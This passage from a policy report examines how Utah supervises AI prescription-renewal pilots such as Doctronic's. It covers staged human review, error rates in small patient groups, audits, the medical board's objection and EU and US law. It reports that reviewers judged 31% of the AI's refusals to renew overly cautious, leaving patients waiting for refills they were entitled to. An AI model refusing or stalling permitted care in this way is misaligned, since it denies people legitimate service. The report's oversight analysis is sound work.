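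### Rare-disease drugs as a model

The FDA already accepts smaller studies for some very rare diseases. In September 2025, it announced a process called the Rare Disease Evidence Principles, according to FDA Law Blog's *Commissioner Makary and Center Directors Tidmarsh and Prasad Announce 2 New Programs* (2025). The FDA's *CDER/CBER Rare Disease Evidence Principles (RDEP)* requires that the disease a drug treats generally affect fewer than 1,000 people in the United States, be driven by an inborn genetic defect, lead fairly quickly to serious disability or death, and have no adequate alternative treatment.

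For such a drug, one well-controlled study may be enough, even if every patient in it receives the drug. The company also needs strong supporting evidence, such as results from laboratory models, signs that the drug corrects the underlying defect, or records of how untreated patients fare. The legal standard for approval stays the same, and the FDA may require more data afterwards.

The FDA has made other, similar proposals. In *Does The FDA's Plausible Mechanism Pathway Revolutionize The Way All Risks Are Analyzed?*, Mark Witcher describes separate guidance on "plausible mechanisms" as a shift from evidence based on data to evidence based on how a treatment works. In October 2026, the FDA (2026) began asking for public comments on a broader framework for rare-disease drugs.

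A similar package for an AI might combine a single test on all the patients the developer can find, a medical explanation of why the tool should work in them, a hidden-group test of its detector, and a duty to keep collecting results. This would be far better than the present situation, where a device can be labelled for children after testing only in adults.

The comparison is weaker for autonomous use, though. Regulators accept more uncertainty about a drug when patients will otherwise decline and nothing else can help them. A patient with a rare disease who cannot use an autonomous AI can usually see a clinician instead, so the fourth condition holds only where patients cannot reach a clinician. There, the AI has to be better than no care, which is a much lower standard than matching a specialist.

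The small drug studies also work partly because the disease has a predictable course. If untreated children always lose the ability to walk by age five, and eight of ten treated children are still walking at seven, the benefit is obvious without a comparison group. An AI's mistakes are seldom so easy to see. Even if it diagnoses ten out of ten patients correctly, its true error rate could still be one in four.

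## Extending an AI's authority in stages and monitoring the results

Tests before launch leave so much uncertainty about small groups of patients that some evidence has to come from real use. Regulators can limit the danger by extending an AI's authority in stages. At first, a clinician approves each decision before it takes effect. If the results are good, decisions take effect immediately and a clinician checks each one afterwards. In the last stage, clinicians check only a sample.

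A doctor can catch a mistake before it reaches the patient only in the first stage. In the second, a doctor might see on Friday that the AI renewed a pregnant woman's lisinopril on Monday. The doctor can phone her, but she may already have taken four tablets. In the third, nobody reviews most cases, so a patient can keep taking the wrong drug until the supply runs out.

### Utah's conditions for less review

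| Company | Checks before the prescription goes out | Checks afterwards | Later checks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Doctronic | First 250 in each medication group | Next 1,000 | Monthly sample |
| Legion | First 250, with over 98% agreement | Next 1,000, with over 99% agreement | Monthly random sample |
| Nolla | Every case, by two doctors, until agreement reaches 95% over hundreds of cases with no missed hard stops | Weekly review | Monthly audit of at least 10% of cases |

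Agreement here means that the reviewing doctors would have made the same decision. Even if Doctronic reaches the number, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy still has to approve its move from the first stage to the second.

Doctronic originally needed 250 prescriptions in total, so 250 blood pressure renewals could have cleared the AI to renew antidepressants it had hardly handled. The state later required 250 in each medication group. Medical Economics (2026) reported a count per drug class as early as January, so the company may have planned to work that way before the contract required it. For the second stage, Fierce Healthcare's *Inside Doctronic’s AI prescription refill pilot program in Utah* describes a check of 10% of cases, while Healthesystems describes a review of all 1,000.

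The reason for counting each medication group separately also applies to patient groups. More than 98% agreement on 250 cases allows up to four disagreements. If five of those patients belonged to a small group, the AI could be wrong about four of them, match the doctors on everyone else, and still advance. With a 95% threshold, it could be wrong about all five.

Nolla's ban on missed hard stops mostly closes this loophole for children and pregnant patients, because the app has a hard stop for each. It does less for patients whose spots come from a rare disease that looks like acne. The ban also works only if somebody notices the miss. If a patient answers the pregnancy question wrongly, two doctors who read that answer will both agree with the AI.

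### Staging by patient group

If 2% of the first 250 patients are pregnant, that is five people. Even if the AI makes no errors with those five, its true error rate for pregnant patients could still be as high as 45%. The next 1,000 patients would add 20 more pregnant patients, and with no errors in all 25 cases, the true rate could still be as high as 11%.

Alternatively, the AI could be required to qualify for each stage separately for each patient group, as it now does for each medication group. This would require a reliable record of who belongs to each group, reviewers who know the group well, and a separate count of cases and errors. Patients would stay under full review until the AI qualified for their group, even if it had advanced to a later stage for others.

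The difficulty is time. Nonalgorithmic's *Who renews your prescription?* (2026) cites state data, published by the Utah radio station KUER, that show 2,317 refill requests to Doctronic from January to September 2026. That is about 257 a month. If 2% came from pregnant patients:

- 250 cases would take 12,500 requests, or about four years.
- 300 error-free cases, enough to support an error rate below 1%, would take 15,000 requests, or nearly five years.
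- 250 cases in each of ten medication groups would take about 40 years, even with requests spread evenly.

Utah allows a pilot to run for 12 months, with up to two 12-month extensions. At that pace, Doctronic would receive about 185 requests from pregnant patients over three years. The number of patients would be smaller, because many people come back almost immediately to renew a second or third medicine, the company's co-founder Matt Pavelle told Fierce Healthcare.

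A company could speed this up by recruiting through obstetric clinics, and states could pool results from the same version of a product. But there is little need to hurry. At 257 requests a month, full review of every pregnant patient would mean about five reviews a month. That number would grow with the service but stay at 2% of the reviews needed to cover everyone. For a disease that affects one person in 10,000, Doctronic would wait more than three years for a single request, so full review should be permanent for anyone known to have it.

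Regulators could also tie the stages of an AI's authority to the time since a patient's first renewal. In its May memorandum, the Utah Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy proposed that patients on certain blood thinners start with a 30-day supply, see a physician at about day 90 and receive a physician's review twice a year after that. For long-term prednisone, a steroid, it proposed a visit at day 60 and then every three months. A similar schedule would suit pregnant patients, for whom the right dose can change within weeks.

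### What the Utah results show

In May 2026, the state published results from Doctronic's first five months. According to Fierce Healthcare, the AI recommended renewal in 72% of cases. Physicians doing the first review agreed with 91% of those recommendations and asked for more information on the other 9%.

A second physician reviewed the cases in which the first had asked for more information, and counting approval by either one raised agreement to 97%. This figure is biased in the AI's favor, because the second review could only turn disagreements into agreements. The 655 approvals got no second review, which some might have failed. A first-review figure of 91% would fall below both Legion's and Nolla's thresholds, though the companies may define agreement differently.

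Physicians disagree with each other, so 100% agreement with the AI was never a realistic target. State of Utah's *Healthcare AI*, a set of slides officials prepared for the medical board, reports that reviewers agreed with the AI about as often as they agreed with one another. That is reassuring about routine cases, but two reviewers can miss the same problem, and both saw only the information the AI had gathered.

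The slides also describe the system as generally showing "overcaution, which is good". Reviewers considered escalation appropriate in 69% of the cases in which the AI did not recommend renewal, and overly cautious in the other 31%. Doctronic's other co-founder, Adam Oskowitz, said the company could tune the system to approve more. That could help many patients who now wait unnecessarily, but loosening one threshold for everyone could harm small groups. For example, the unnecessary escalations may come mostly from healthy adults and the necessary ones from pregnant patients. The company should check which patients were in the 31% before changing anything.

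Of the 2,317 requests through September, the AI completed fewer than 600. If it had recommended renewal for 72% of all requests, that number would be about 1,670, so the published percentages probably describe only requests that reached a clinical decision. The others may have failed an identity check, been for a medicine not on the list, or been abandoned. The new condition will also be hard to meet at this volume, because 600 completed prescriptions could fill at most two medication groups of 250.

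Both reviewing physicians disagreed with the AI over a safety concern in 13 renewals. If those were among the fewer than 600 completed requests, the rate was above 2%. This is compatible with Doctronic having publicly reported no adverse events, because a physician in the first stage can stop a bad renewal before the patient gets it.

Most of the evidence so far comes from Doctronic's own physicians. Utah is checking it with 10 volunteer clinicians, and *Utah launches health care AI push with new clinical pilots, outside evaluators* (Stevens, 2026) reported in October that outside evaluators were joining the programme. According to The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026), the only earlier publication on the technology was a paper by company scientists in which the AI's diagnoses matched doctors' in 80% of 500 telehealth consultations. That result provides little evidence about refills, because diagnosing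 a new complaint is a different task from renewing a medicine.

None of the published results seem to separate pregnant patients, teenagers or people with rare conditions from everyone else. About three months into the pilot, Utah's Office of Artificial Intelligence Policy wrote in its *Doctronic AI Regulatory Mitigation Agreement* that the state had put core safety measures first and planned to collect data on specific patient populations later. That order makes sense for measuring economic benefits but is backwards for safety, because the results needed to decide whether to reduce review would arrive after it had been reduced.

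It is also unclear what has happened since the first year ended. The state gives the pilot's term as October 2025 to October 2026 and says it will continue only if the state decides to extend it. The state does not seem to have announced an extension, but Nonalgorithmic's *Utah tested autonomous AI. Now it writes down the rules of engagement* (2026), published on 1 December, describes the pilot as running under a state agreement. Doctronic was still in the first stage about seven months after its January launch, and there appears to be no announcement that it has moved to the second.

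### The medical board's objection

On 20 April 2026, 11 of the 14 members of Utah's medical licensing board signed a letter calling for the pilot's immediate suspension. They complained that the board had learned of the agreement only after the service went live (Utah Medical Licensing Board, 2026). They also argued that each refill requires a fresh assessment and belongs with licensed practitioners, a passage quoted in Fierce Healthcare's *Utah Medical Licensing Board urges state to shut down Doctronic*. Alan Smith, a family doctor who chairs the board, later told the Associated Press that when he sees patients after six months, their medical history or situation has often changed.

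The state refused the next day. Officials pointed out in *DOPL and OAIP Response to Board Concerns* (Utah Department of Commerce, 2026) that a physician was still reviewing every renewal before it reached a pharmacy, that several medical professionals had examined the plan before launch, and that the state could change or cancel the pilot if it missed its safety benchmarks. They also objected that the board should have agreed on the letter in a public meeting. They invited the board to help review the data, and the two sides have since set up a joint working group. The consumer group Public Citizen (2026) backed the call for suspension, while the American College of Physicians (2026) urged the board to press for stronger safeguards.

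The state had the stronger argument on immediate suspension, because a physician as well as the AI must approve each prescription in the first stage. But the state did not answer the board's main worry, which was about the later stages. A woman who has become pregnant since her last prescription, for example, needs a fresh assessment, and after the first stage no physician would make one before she got her tablets.

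The state has since moved closer to the board's position on this point. On 24 November, Utah's AI office posted draft legislation for 2027 that would define "meaningful review" as a licensed provider evaluating the specific output for the specific patient before it takes effect. Checking only a sample, checking afterwards, or review by a clinician with too many cases or too little information would not count. Nonalgorithmic reports that systems without meaningful review could operate in Utah only under a temporary agreement like Doctronic's. The second and third stages would not meet that definition of review, though they are still ways of monitoring an AI.

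### Monitoring each group

Random sampling is slow to find errors in small groups. A 10% audit of 257 monthly requests covers about 26 cases, so if 2% of patients are pregnant, it includes about one pregnant patient every two months. If the AI were wrong about one in five pregnant patients, the audit would find an error about every ten months. Auditing every pregnant patient would take about five reviews a month and find about one error a month. The sample should therefore include everyone from small groups and a random share of the rest.

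Even a full audit cannot find patients whom the AI put in the wrong group. A company can estimate how many the AI misses by comparing its escalation rates with the expected rates. If the company estimates from birth statistics that 2% of the women using its service are pregnant, but the AI refers only 0.5% for pregnancy, then either the AI is missing most of them or pregnant women are avoiding the service.

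Later records can identify individual cases the AI missed. If a woman gave birth to a full-term baby on 1 October, she conceived in early January, so she was pregnant when her lisinopril was renewed in March, whatever she told the AI. Matching renewals with birth records would make it possible to count these missed hard stops, but months too late to help the women. The count would also leave out pregnancies that ended in miscarriage, and linking the records requires patients' permission or a legal basis.

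Patients who don't get a renewal need follow-up as well. More than 1,700 of Doctronic's requests through September ended without the AI completing them, and there seem to be no published figures on how many of those patients got their medicine elsewhere. Doctronic could use Surescripts, the prescription network it already works with, to check whether a pharmacy dispensed anything in the next two weeks. It would have to look for substitutes too, because for some patients a different medicine is right, such as labetalol in place of lisinopril.

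Registries can follow patients for longer. When an AI refers a pregnant patient, it could offer her a place in a registry for the medicine she takes, which would help fill the evidence gap and monitor the AI. Researchers can also use rare-disease registries to identify newly diagnosed patients and review what the AI did in the year before diagnosis, when their symptoms still looked ordinary. People who join registries are often better informed or more seriously ill than those who don't, so registry results cannot give a reliable error rate for the whole group.

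### When to go back to full review

In Utah's care-pathway pilots, such as Nolla's, the company must report any severe adverse event or critical system failure within 24 hours, and the whole service returns to full review. This rule suits a single serious failure, but a run of smaller mistakes in one group of patients would not trigger it.

Each patient group needs its own trigger, and the right one depends on how serious the consequences of a false alarm are. In a service with 60 pregnant patients a year, an AI that is wrong about 1% of them would make an average of 0.6 errors a year, while one that is wrong about 5% would make three.

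| Return to full review after | Chance in a year if 1% are errors | Chance in a year if 5% are errors |
|---|---|---|
| One error | 45% | 95% |
| Two errors | 12% | 81% |

Waiting for a second error avoids most false alarms but lets the worse AI continue for the whole year about one time in five. Acting on the first error seems clearly better, since full review of this group means checking only about five cases a month. A service with thousands of pregnant patients would instead need a rule based on the error rate.

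A software update should also return the group to full review. Last year's 60 patients were seen by the earlier model, and an update that improves average accuracy can still make the AI worse for a small group. Scripted tests can check the rules overnight, but full review should continue until enough real cases have built up again.

### Legal duties in Europe and the United States

The EU's AI Act has the most direct rules on who must be in the data. It treats AI as high-risk if an outside body must assess it as a medical device or as a safety component of one. Developers must train, validate and test high-risk systems on data that are relevant and sufficiently representative for the system's intended purpose, with suitable statistical properties for the people it is meant to be used on. They must also consider whether the system is likely to harm people under 18 or other vulnerable groups.

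These duties leave a large gap. The data must match the product's intended purpose, so a company that labels its product for adults need not collect any data on children. The duty to consider under-18s is broader, but a company can consider a risk to them without measuring it.

The duties are also not yet in force. The Digital Omnibus, an amendment that took effect in July 2026, postponed them to 2 August 2028 for AI in products such as medical devices and to 2 December 2027 for other high-risk uses (The National Law Review, *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force*, 2026). A system already on the market before the relevant date is exempt unless its design changes significantly afterward. In the meantime, EU medical-device law still requires clinical evidence for a device's intended patients.

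In the United States, most of the relevant FDA documents are guidance, which companies do not legally have to follow. Guidance from 2017 recommends that device studies report results by age, race and ethnicity. Draft guidance from January 2025 on AI-enabled devices recommends testing on data that represent the intended patients and reporting performance for subgroups. A developer with six children in its study could follow this advice and still learn very little about how its device performs in children.

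The law lets companies agree planned updates with the FDA in advance. The company describes each change, how it will test it and what could go wrong. If the FDA authorises the plan, the company can make those changes without a new application. A developer could use such a plan to retrain a model for a group of patients once it has enough of their data. For patients missing from the original data, the plan should set a minimum number of new test cases and a maximum error rate, since a promise to "improve performance in children" would be too vague to check.

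This FDA guidance currently does little to constrain the Utah pilots. Associated Press' *Is AI ready to refill prescriptions?* (2026) reports that the FDA has signalled it does not plan to intervene, which leaves the state to supervise the pilots, including through its contracts.

On 28 December 2026, a federal rule ends the requirement for certified health record systems to disclose how their predictive tools were built and how well they perform, so hospitals will have less information about these tools. Utah's draft law would instead require hospitals to obtain that information before using a tool and to state in writing which patients they use it on. It would also let patients sue whoever controls an autonomous system, including its developer, for malpractice, which would give companies a financial reason to find out where their systems fail.

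### Copying the rules for children's medicines

One proposal for clinical AI is to copy the combination of requirements and rewards that regulators use to get medicines tested in children. Under the US Pediatric Research Equity Act of 2003, a company seeking approval for a new drug generally has to study it in children for the same use. The FDA can waive this requirement if the disease does not occur in children, or postpone the studies so that adults don't have to wait for the drug. Under a separate law, a company that carries out paediatric studies at the FDA's written request gets six extra months of protection from competitors. The EU has similar rules.

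The duty would transfer well to AI. A company with a chest X-ray reader for adults would have to submit a plan for testing it in children or explain why children would never need it. The company could no longer avoid this by labelling the product "adults only". The existing US duty for devices is much weaker. Companies must provide readily available information on children who have the condition, and the duty covers the approval route for the highest-risk devices, which few AI devices take.

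Six more months without competition can be worth a fortune for a successful drug, because other companies are waiting to sell copies. The same protection would be worth little for an AI product, because rivals usually enter the market with their own software. The FDA already waives application fees for devices intended only for children, yet its list had just five such AI products. Payment would probably be a stronger incentive, for example a higher fee for an AI exam that has proved accurate in children.

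A draft bill from Senator Bill Cassidy would have Medicare test paying for AI that performs a clinical function by itself. Medicare mainly covers people aged 65 and over, so the payments would favour tools for older adults. Medicaid covers many US children and pays for about four in ten births, so it would be a better programme for encouraging tools for children and pregnant patients.

Copying the medicine rules would also leave out pregnant patients and patients with rare diseases, because US law does not require drug trials in pregnancy, and the duty to test drugs in children exempts most drugs for rare diseases. For pregnancy, lawmakers could require a developer either to test its AI in pregnant patients or to show that its rules identify them and refer them to a clinician. For rare diseases, no company can recruit enough patients alone, so a shared test collection would probably achieve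 more than a duty on each company. Every developer would have to use the collection, and none could train on it.
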